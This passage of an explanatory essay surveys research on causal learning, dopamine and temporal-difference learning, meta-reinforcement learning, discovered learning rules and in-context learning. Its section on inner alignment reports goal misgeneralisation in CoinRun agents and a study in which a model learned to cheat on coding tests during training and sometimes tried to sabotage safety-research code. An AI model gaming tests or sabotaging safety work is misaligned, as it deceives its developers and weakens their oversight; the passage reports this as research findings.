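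Some experiments supported this. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM failed on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable clue and the digit was the unreliable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits and found that IRM never beat ordinary training, whereas removing the colour worked perfectly.

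The broadest test came from two of IRM's own inventors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common test for methods that train on several sources of images (domains) and must then work on a new one. It compared nine methods on seven datasets, with one domain held out each time. Each method got the same random search of 20 settings, and the pair repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training on the pooled data was as good as anything else. It also beat the best earlier published result on each of the four datasets they checked:

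| Dataset | What differs between domains | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of handwritten digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Style of the pictures | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Some of this advantage came from a larger network, since DomainBed used ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18. But the specialised methods still gained little within DomainBed, where all the methods had the same network and the same amount of tuning.

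Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also showed why earlier comparisons were hard to trust. Every method has settings, such as λ, and the best ones for a new domain are unknown in advance. If researchers choose them by looking at the new domain, they have used the test data. In the 2021 version of the study, IRM averaged 52.0% on the coloured digits and ordinary training 51.5% when settings were chosen using only the training domains. With settings chosen using data from the test domain, IRM got 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. (These are averages over three versions of the task, each with a different environment held out, so they aren't comparable with the original numbers.) IRM could produce a network that ignored colour, but researchers could not have identified it from validation scores on the training domains.

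In 2024 Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the idea more directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. For 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education, they used background knowledge to choose the features that were plausible causes of the outcome. Models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to these features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The restricted models' accuracy also fell by at least as much when the domain changed. This is probably the most damaging result for the practical claim, because the researchers chose the causal features by hand, so a failure to discover them can't explain the result.

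### How the theory and the benchmarks can both be right

The theory protects against the worst possible change, while the benchmarks measure performance on a few real ones. The example with X₁, Y and X₂ shows how different these can be. With s = 10, predicting Y from its cause alone gives an average squared error of 10. Adding the effect X₂ cuts this to 0.91. Now suppose conditions change and the noise in X₂, whose variance was 1, increases to v. The error of the formula that uses both clues becomes

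(10 + 100 · v) / 121

This reaches 10 only when v = 12, so the noise in the effect must grow twelvefold before the causal predictor is better. If someone sets X₂ to a million, however, the causal predictor is far better. Nastl and Hardt's new domains were different hospitals, states or populations, and those differences seem more like moderate noise than like setting X₂ to a million.

The benchmarks may also contain few misleading clues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in all their datasets except the coloured digits, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled a dog. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) makes a related distinction. If only the mix of images changes and each image keeps its correct label, ordinary training approaches the right answer as data grow, and IRM has no clear advantage.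 If the label influences a clue, as it did with the colours, or a hidden factor influences both, ordinary training stays biased however much data it gets.

Restricting a network to causal features lowers its accuracy in ordinary conditions but protects against large errors when a strong non-causal clue stops being predictive or reverses. The restriction makes sense only if a user has some reason to expect that kind of change, and even then IRM doesn't reliably provide the protection.

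### What a fully robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, a system can't be robust to every change without any causal knowledge, something the benchmarks don't establish. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision to maximise a known score. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best achievable one. If the regret stays small under a large enough set of interventions on the environment, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score.

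The proof works by watching the agent change its mind. Suppose an agent gets one point for betting correctly on whether a fire alarm is sounding. Smoke sets off the alarm with probability 0.8, and without smoke it sounds with probability 0.1. A researcher who knows neither number, and sees only the bets, can recover both:

1. The researcher tells the agent that with probability q somebody has made smoke, and that otherwise somebody has forced the alarm to stay silent. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.8q.
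2. An optimal agent bets on the alarm only if 0.8q is more than one half, so its bet switches at q = 0.625. The researcher computes 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
3. The researcher repeats this for a room without smoke, where the alternative is that somebody has forced the alarm to sound. The bet now switches at q = 0.556, which gives 0.1.

The two probabilities differ, so smoke influences the alarm. The general proof does this for every variable, working backwards from those that affect the score directly.

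If an imperfect agent can lose up to 0.05 points on average, its first switch can come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the researcher's estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84 instead of 0.8. For small regrets, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may become undetectable. Conversely, Richens and Everitt proved that an approximate causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret under these interventions.

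The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, which covers classification but excludes most control tasks. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and never its average. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has happened, but this makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to decisions that do influence the environment.

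The theorem's most demanding condition is that the agent must do well under every mixture of local changes to every relevant variable. No benchmark tests anything close to that range, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network just because it handles sketches after training on photographs. Richens and Everitt expect that some causal knowledge can still be recovered from agents that handle fewer changes, though less.

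They see the result as support for causal representation learning, because any method that achieves strong robustness must end up with causal knowledge. That follows, but the theorem holds for any training method and architecture, so an ordinary network that became robust enough would also have learned a causal model without anyone building one in. The theorem also implies that if the training data aren't enough to determine whether labels cause features or features cause labels, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes.

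### Agents with many goals

A follow-up drops the changing environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in one fixed environment that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose the agent's chance of reaching any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine every P with an error of at most

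√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. Longer goals therefore require a better model. Rare events are an exception, and the agent may not need to know about an event with probability 0.001 at all, because the error at 51 steps could be 0.007, which is larger than the probability itself.

The proof again relies on choices between two options. A researcher can let the agent choose whether to make an action succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches is close to n times the action's probability of success. This method needs goals of more than one step, since an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, as Richens and colleagues proved.

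They tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended it to environments that the agent sees only in part.

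The follow-up also shows that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose X influences Y within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal by predicting the two together, without knowing which influences which. It needs to know the direction only if something interferes with one of them, as when someone hands out umbrellas on a dry day. A system that can do many different tasks may therefore still fail when its environment changes.

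### The causal knowledge people use

People don't have a complete causal model of their surroundings either, and Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that they don't need one. If a cat knocks a vase off a shelf, a physicist could describe how the energy of the impact spread cracks through countless molecules. Most people would say that the cat broke the vase, which is a crude account but enough to decide where to put the next one.

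Lange and Kording criticise the structural causal model, the standard formal tool in this area, which represents the world as a fixed set of variables joined by one-way arrows without loops. They accept that it has led to advances, but people seem to do several things that it expresses awkwardly. People transfer causal knowledge between similar kinds of objects, so someone who knows about cups can work out what a bowl will do. They build a new small model for each situation, at whatever level of detail the goal requires. They also act to discover causes, which is often much easier than inferring them from passive observation (a later section covers children's experiments).

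Lange and Kording therefore advise machine-learning researchers to work less on proving that a method will find the true causal structure and more on approximate models that are useful for acting. This fits the benchmark evidence rather well, since strict causal methods gained little where the world changed moderately, and a rough model might capture most of that benefit with less work. But they propose a research programme, not an algorithm, so there is no ablation or matched baseline to measure how much an approximate, human-like causal model would help.

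They also argue that scale alone can't solve causal problems. Students who spend the least time on homework tend to get the highest grades, but this doesn't mean that struggling students should spend less time on it. Aptitude may influence both, and a million more records of the same kind won't show whether it does. Finding out requires expert knowledge or data from interventions. This is right about records of homework and grades, but it matters less for a system trained on a large part of human writing, which includes expert knowledge and reports of many experiments.

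### Do language models reason about causes?

Language models may give the right causal answer by working it out or by repeating what someone has already written. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 identified the cause in 97% of a standard set of paired variables, such as altitude and temperature. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued the same year that such models are "causal parrots", which reproduce causal facts from their training text without having a causal model. A high score on familiar pairs can't show which they are doing, because many textbooks explain how altitude affects temperature.

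An experiment with the board game Othello avoids that problem. As Richens and Everitt recount, researchers trained a small transformer only to predict legal moves, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. The network behaved much as if it had a causal model of the game. But Othello has a few simple rules, and its board is far easier to represent than the world people write about.

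In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (2025), Hanna Dettki and colleagues tested people and four language models on reasoning that memory alone can't supply. In each problem, two independent causes could produce the same effect. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but GPT-4o and Claude often came closer than people did to the correct answers under probability theory. This weakens the case that machines need human-like causal thinking, at least for small problems with clearly stated causes.

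*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used harder questions written as computer code. An intervention question asks what will happen if someone changes a variable, while a counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular past case, which requires first working out the hidden facts of that case. For example, if a program adds a hidden number to its input and an input of 3 gave 7, one must infer that the hidden number is 4 to work out that an input of 5 would have given 9. Strong models of the time, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate on counterfactual questions than on intervention questions. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of that gap is probably out of date.

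The researchers also trained smaller models to close the gap, and the results depended on the training method. Models that learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning improved on problems like the training ones but got worse at counterfactual maths word problems. Models that learned by reinforcement learning improved on both, although they had trained only on code. This transfer would not be expected from models that only repeated their training data. Both groups faced the same kind of causal problem and neither had any causal structure built in, so the difference in generalisation came from the training method.

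## Dopamine, the prefrontal cortex and networks that learn to learn

Reinforcement learning, which gave those small models their better transfer, also provides one of the closest matches between an algorithm and recordings from the brain, involving dopamine, a chemical that helps neurons learn from reward. This match later led researchers at DeepMind to propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, to do its own, faster kind of reinforcement learning.

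### Learning from surprise

In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward to expect from situation s onwards. When it moves on to situation s′ and collects a reward r, it calculates its error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by a small fraction of δ.

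Suppose a monkey's estimate is 0.5 just before it receives a drop of juice worth 1, and nothing follows the juice. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the learner corrects a tenth of its error each time, the estimate rises to 0.55 after this drop and approaches 1 after many, as the error shrinks towards 0. Because the formula includes V(s′), value also spreads backwards. A light that reliably comes before the juice takes on the juice's value, so the learner can give credit to early events.

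In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons behave much like δ. Schultz had recorded from these neurons in monkeys that were learning that a signal meant juice. With juice worth 1 and γ set to 1, the formula and the recordings line up as follows:

| Event | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before the monkey has learned anything | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
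| Signal, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause |

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed TD learning in the 1980s, partly from psychological theories of how animals learn by conditioning, and it later helped to explain how neurons behave.

In 2020 neuroscience borrowed an idea from engineering. Machine-learning researchers had found that game-playing systems often do better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way to do this is to keep many estimates that learn at different rates from better-than-expected and worse-than-expected rewards, and that together describe the spread. If a reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an estimate that learns equally fast from both settles at 0.5. One that learns three times as fast from better-than-expected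 rewards settles at 0.75, and one that learns three times as fast from worse-than-expected rewards settles at 0.25.

Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard found signs of distributional reinforcement learning in mice that received unpredictable amounts of liquid. The same middling reward made some dopamine neurons fire more and others fire less, as if each compared it with a different prediction. Neurons with higher predictions also tended to amplify positive errors more. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found that the same scheme explains neurons in the frontal cortex of macaques better than the version that predicts only the average reward.

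### A rival account of dopamine

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the standard view with a model called ANCCR. They proposed that the animal looks back from a reward to what came before it, and that dopamine signals which events are probable causes. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a review from October 2026, the memory trace in this model fades at a rate that depends on the usual time between rewards.

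Looking forwards from a cue and looking backwards from a reward can give very different answers. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, juice follows 20 of the rings, and juice never comes without a bell. The chance of juice after a bell is only 20%, but the chance that a bell came before the juice is 100%. The backward-looking model can also reproduce the monkey recordings of the 1990s, so those recordings don't show which of the two accounts is right.

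A newer finding is harder to reconcile with the standard view. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in February 2026, reports that the amount animals learn from each reward increases in exact proportion to the time between rewards. The total time an animal needed to learn stayed the same although the number of rewards varied 20-fold. Ordinary TD learning corrects a fixed fraction of the error at each trial, so it would need a similar number of trials whatever the gap. Making that fraction grow with the gap would probably fit the data, but the backward-looking model predicts the proportional relationship without this adjustment.

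Some evidence also supports the standard view. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue meant a reward and then gave them extra rewards. The learned association weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue announced them, which Qian and colleagues took as support for forward-looking learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, replies that the animals may have grouped the two cues together. Every announced reward would then still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association. This explanation is plausible but needs an added assumption about how animals group cues. The dispute remains open, and it matters for the theory of the prefrontal cortex, which assumes that dopamine carries a prediction error.

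### Two loops

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The food stayed with the same object for six trials while the objects swapped sides at random, and then Harlow brought out two new objects. At first the monkeys were slow to find the right object. After a great deal of practice they had learned how to learn this kind of problem, and needed only one trial with each new pair. If the first object they tried covered the food, they kept choosing it, and if it didn't, they switched to the other.

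This is meta-learning, and it involves two loops. An inner loop adapts quickly within one task, and an outer loop makes slow changes over many tasks to produce a good inner loop.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built this into a recurrent network. Earlier work had shown that a recurrent network with fixed weights can keep learning through changes in its internal state, if it receives the correct answer to the previous question as an input. Wang and colleagues gave the network its previous action and previous reward instead. The basic experiment used two slot machines:

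1. At the start of each episode, a program picks each machine's chance of paying out at random, and the network's internal state goes back to its starting point.
2. The network makes 100 pulls. Before each pull it receives its last choice, the reward from that choice and the number of the trial.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which uses a version of δ, adjusts the weights slightly so that the network earns more in future episodes.
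4. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on 300 new pairs of machines.

The score is regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse machine. If the machines pay out 75% and 25% of the time, each wrong pull adds 0.5 to the regret, so eight add 4. With frozen weights, the network tried both machines and then settled on the better one, taking longer when the machines were similar. Its regret was lower than that of two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but higher than that of the Gittins index, the best possible method for this problem. The reported regret is an average over the best five of 100 training settings, which the team chose on separate episodes. When the team removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network did no better than chance.

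The outer loop can also teach the network when to give up reward for information. Another experiment had eleven machines and allowed only five pulls. One machine paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, an amount that identified the machine paying 5. Searching the other ten machines one at a time would earn 11 on average. Pulling the informative machine once and then the best one four times earns about 20.5. The trained network used this strategy, but UCB and Thompson sampling could not use the information.

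### How far the learned algorithm transfers

The inner loop adapts to new tasks, but only in ways that suited the tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested this by training networks on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying out added up to 100%, so a loss on one machine suggested that the other paid out more often. On such pairs, these networks used the link well and beat a network trained on unrelated machines, but they did worse than that network on unrelated machines.

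Suppose the left machine pays out 70% of the time and the right one 90%. A player who assumes that the chances add up to 100% finds that the left machine pays out often, concludes that the right one pays out only about 30% of the time, and never tries it. The outer loop had given the network an inductive bias that was right for the training tasks but wrong for these.

Within the linked family, transfer was better but uneven. Networks trained on pairs with chances of 75% and 25% did about as well on the hard pairs (60% and 40%) as networks trained on the hard pairs themselves. Training only on the hard pairs transferred poorly to the rest, possibly because the network never learned the problem properly.

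Wang and colleagues also built a simulated version of Harlow's task, with photographs shown on a screen, and tested the network on 1,000 photographs it had never seen. It usually picked the right one from the second trial on, since the rule was the same as in training. But even with the best settings and the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached top performance, so the outer loop often failed to find the strategy.

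### Planning without a planner

Model-free learners repeat whatever earned a reward, while model-based learners use a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Neuroscientists distinguish the two with the two-step task. A player chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to room 1 and action B to room 2, but one time in five the player ends up in the other room. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

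Suppose the player chooses A, lands in room 2 by a fluke and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner switches to B, because B leads to room 2 more often. If room 2 is the rich one, B earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on average and A earns 0.26.

People and rats usually show signs of model-based learning. The network also showed them with its weights frozen, although the outer loop had trained it with a model-free algorithm. Its prediction errors looked model-based too. In the 2018 version of the experiment, a planner that knew the task's structure accounted for 89% of the variation in these errors, and a model-free learner accounted for almost none of the rest.

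This doesn't prove that the network plans. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a model-free learner can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, for example by keeping track of which room is currently rich. They suspected that their network worked like this. The network was also more consistent than people, whose choices and brain signals show a mixture of both kinds of learning in this task, which neuroscientists designed to tell the two apart.

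### The theory and the animals

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) uses the network as a theory of the brain. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it form a recurrent network. In the outer loop, dopamine slowly adjusts the network's synapses. In the inner loop, the network's activity can adapt within seconds without any change in the synapses.

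The theory explains some results that had puzzled neuroscientists. In one experiment, a monkey looked at a target on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice, and the sides swapped from time to time. When the monkey discovered the swap on one side, its dopamine neurons immediately changed their response to the other side too, although it had not yet tried that side again. Simple TD learning would have to update each side separately. In the model, the estimate V comes from the recurrent network, which has learned that the two sides always swap together, so δ changes for both at once.

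The model also matched the results of a study in which people learned faster when the odds were changing quickly than when they were stable. The outer loop's learning rate was 0.00005, but the learning rate in the network's behaviour was far larger, and it rose and fell with the pace of change. About 37% of the network's units tracked how changeable the odds were, and brain scans had shown that a region of the human frontal cortex does the same.

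The researchers did not tune the model to fit the animal data, which counts in its favour, but they looked only for broad similarities and already knew the results it had to explain. For the comparison with Harlow's monkeys, they averaged only the 14 of 50 networks that mastered their version of his task. The theory's untested predictions were more informative. For example, disabling the prefrontal cortex should remove knowledge of task structure from dopamine signals.

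Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) came closer to a real test in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They trained mice on a choice task in which the better option kept changing, and the mice improved their strategy over many sessions. When the team interfered with an enzyme that synapses need in order to change, in the orbitofrontal cortex (part of the prefrontal cortex), the mice no longer improved from session to session. In expert mice, the same interference did not impair learning from trial to trial, but silencing the region's activity did.

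This matches the theory's split between slow learning in the synapses and fast learning in the activity. It doesn't show that dopamine does the slow training, as the theory also claims. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, add that learning to learn appears as a change in how prefrontal activity unfolds.

### Learning the learning rule

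People wrote the outer loop's algorithm in the slot-machine experiments, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (Nature, 2025) asked whether a machine could discover one. An agent normally learns from a loss written by an expert, often with δ in it. Their system, DiscoRL, replaces that formula with a meta-network, which takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets the targets that the agent learns to match.

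The inner loop is an agent's whole training, in which its weights change. In the outer loop, a large population of agents learns in many games, all using the same meta-network. The system then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have altered the agents' rewards, and adjusts it to increase them. The meta-network starts at random, so the first agents learn nothing useful, but the learning rule it provides gradually improves. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. After the rule had been discovered, these were found to track upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's own choices would soon be.

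The team mainly tested whether a rule discovered on some games would work on others. They discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train new agents on two unfamiliar sets of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those sets to the training games to get Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and rules discovered on more, and more varied, games were stronger. An earlier rule, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), was learned mainly in simple grid worlds and could already train agents on Atari.

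Independent tests in 2026 found that Disco103 transfers less evenly to small-scale learning. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on six games, with a short list of numbers as input instead of images. The comparison included DQN, DeepMind's hand-written algorithm from 2015, and Gaspard's rule, GREMLIN, discovered by applying the DiscoRL procedure to 16 games made of random neural networks. Higher scores are better.

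| Game | GREMLIN before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, including two Atari games like those the rule was trained on. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained for much less time, so these results are weak evidence about Disco103 at full size. But they suggest that the rule works better under the conditions in which it was discovered than under others. GREMLIN's results are more surprising, because it improved on its random starting point in all six games despite having trained on meaningless random games. It came close to DQN on the random games but stayed below it on every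 game designed by people. Gaspard could not tell whether more training or more varied games would close the gap.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, traced an apparent strength of the discovered rule Disco103 to a mismatch in the baseline. When Luo reversed the controls in a simple ball-catching game halfway through training, Disco103 recovered far better than DQN, but DQN was still learning from a large store of old experience in which the controls worked the other way. When Luo gave both methods stores of the same size, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied DQN's store at the switch. Luo did find one real strength, which is that Disco103 keeps a memory of how training has gone and so can cope when rewards become a thousand times smaller.

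Cooperative tasks are further from the training games, in which each agent learned alone. Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on them in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*. In the kitchen game Overcooked, the standard method MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar ones. In a short navigation task, teams trained with Disco103 improved by 1.07 points, but this improvement came from the partner. When they paired the trained agent with its original, untrained partner, it did slightly worse than before training.

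A newer approach has language models rewrite the code of learning algorithms. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) improved the average score in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm it tried, with median gains of 32% to 84% depending on the algorithm. Each search optimised for one task, so these gains mostly measure performance on that task. When the search began from stronger public code, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6%. Some of the programs also worked on new tasks, and people can read them, which is hard to do with Disco103. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) prohibited TD errors altogether, and its search still found rules that were competitive with standard algorithms. Dopamine's resemblance to δ is evidence about how animals learn, but it doesn't show that machines need δ.

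### What goal does the inner loop pursue?

Some AI safety researchers use the two-loop picture to predict how advanced systems will generalise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. A trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal is a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making that network's goal match the one it was trained for.

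The standard comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants. But people generally want food, sex, company and status, which used to lead to descendants, and many now use contraception. Training that rewards one thing may similarly produce a system that pursues something else that went along with the reward during training. The slot-machine network shows that training can produce a second learning algorithm inside a network. It doesn't show that the inner algorithm can have a different goal, because on unrelated machines the network was only worse at earning the same reward.

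CoinRun is the best-known test of the part about goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a platform game in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they often passed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

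In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent hardly seemed to be looking for the coin. A simple change to training fixed this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to find it anywhere in the level.

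This resembles the cow on grass, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward during training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong one through reinforcement learning, but not that this agent was a mesa-optimizer, since a habit of running to the right needs no internal search for ways to reach a goal.

Critics object that evolution is the wrong comparison. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection adjusts only the genome, which sets up a brain that learns its values during life. Training adjusts the network's weights directly, so it is more like the learning that dopamine drives than like evolution. On this view, the useful question is whether people come to value what their own reward system reinforced, and they often do. Natural selection has also had only a few generations to respond to contraception, whereas developers can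 notice a failure and retrain the system, as the CoinRun researchers did.

These objections weaken the analogy as a forecast of how often, or how badly, training will go wrong. They don't explain away the failure of CoinRun's agents, whose training adjusted their weights directly. The retraining worked because the researchers had planted the coincidence, so they knew what to vary. In a large system, nobody has a list of everything that coincided with the reward during training.

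Evidence from language models suggests that what a model learns from a reward also depends on what the rewarded behaviour means in context. Neither side of the argument emphasised this, and natural selection has no parallel to it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

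## Learning from examples in the prompt

The slot-machine network learned to learn because Wang and colleagues designed its training for that purpose. Language models developed a similar ability even though their developers trained them only to predict the next word of ordinary text. If a prompt contains the lines "sea → mer" and "bread → pain" followed by "house →", a model will usually write "maison". The examples change the model's answer without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

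### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first large demonstration, using OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. At the time, engineers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as would fit into 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score was the highest at that point for a model that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones.

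Larger models often gained more from the examples than smaller ones. Brown and colleagues described learning from the examples as meta-learning, with training as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner loop. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises a task it saw in training. The TriviaQA result looks more like recognition, because a few dozen trivia questions don't contain the answers to other trivia questions. The examples probably helped by showing what a good answer looks like.

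People now rely on in-context learning whenever they use a language model, mostly without noticing. Later models learned to follow plain instructions, so users need examples less often and add them mainly to show a format or style that is hard to describe. Many models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a programmer can paste in the manual for a tool that didn't exist when the model finished training, and the model can write code for it.

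### Gradient descent without changing the weights

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer reading examples does the equivalent of training a small model on them. They worked this out for linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to data.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to give the answer for input 3. One way to do this is to train a model with a single weight, y = w·x, by gradient descent. The loss is

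L(w) = ½(1·w − 2)² + ½(2·w − 4)²

At w = 0, the slope of the loss is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. A gradient step of size 0.2 moves the weight from 0 to 2, so the prediction for input 3 is 6.

An attention layer can get the same answer without ever computing w. It uses the transformer's attention formula but leaves out the softmax, which makes it linear attention. The inputs 1 and 2 serve as keys, the answers 2 and 4 as values, and the new input 3 as the query:

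1. The layer multiplies the query by each key, which gives scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6.
2. It multiplies each value by its score and adds the results: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30.
3. It scales the total by 0.2, a number stored in its weights, and gets 6.

The two calculations agree for any set of examples, because they multiply the same numbers in a different order:

(η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ) · x = η Σᵢ (x · xᵢ) yᵢ

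The left side is the slope learned in one step from zero, applied to the new input x. The right side is linear attention. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so the same step would need η = 0.4 in their version.)

Further layers can take further steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. The first layer also subtracts this line's predictions from the stored answers, leaving 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. The second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and adds 1.5 to the prediction, giving 4.5, the same result as two steps of gradient descent.

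The existence of such weights does not guarantee that training finds them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples of a new rule. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had derived by hand.

They also tested inputs from a wider range than in training. A fixed step size works only for some inputs. If the examples were (1, 2) and (3, 6), a step of 0.2 would take w to 4, and the prediction for input 3 would be 12 instead of 6. Outside the training range, the error of gradient descent rose quickly, and the trained layer's error rose with it. The comparison with gradient descent therefore predicted how the network would fail on unfamiliar data, which few of the comparisons with the brain have done.

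Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Von Oswald and colleagues call these transformers mesa-optimizers. The inner goal here is to fit the examples, which is also what training rewarded.

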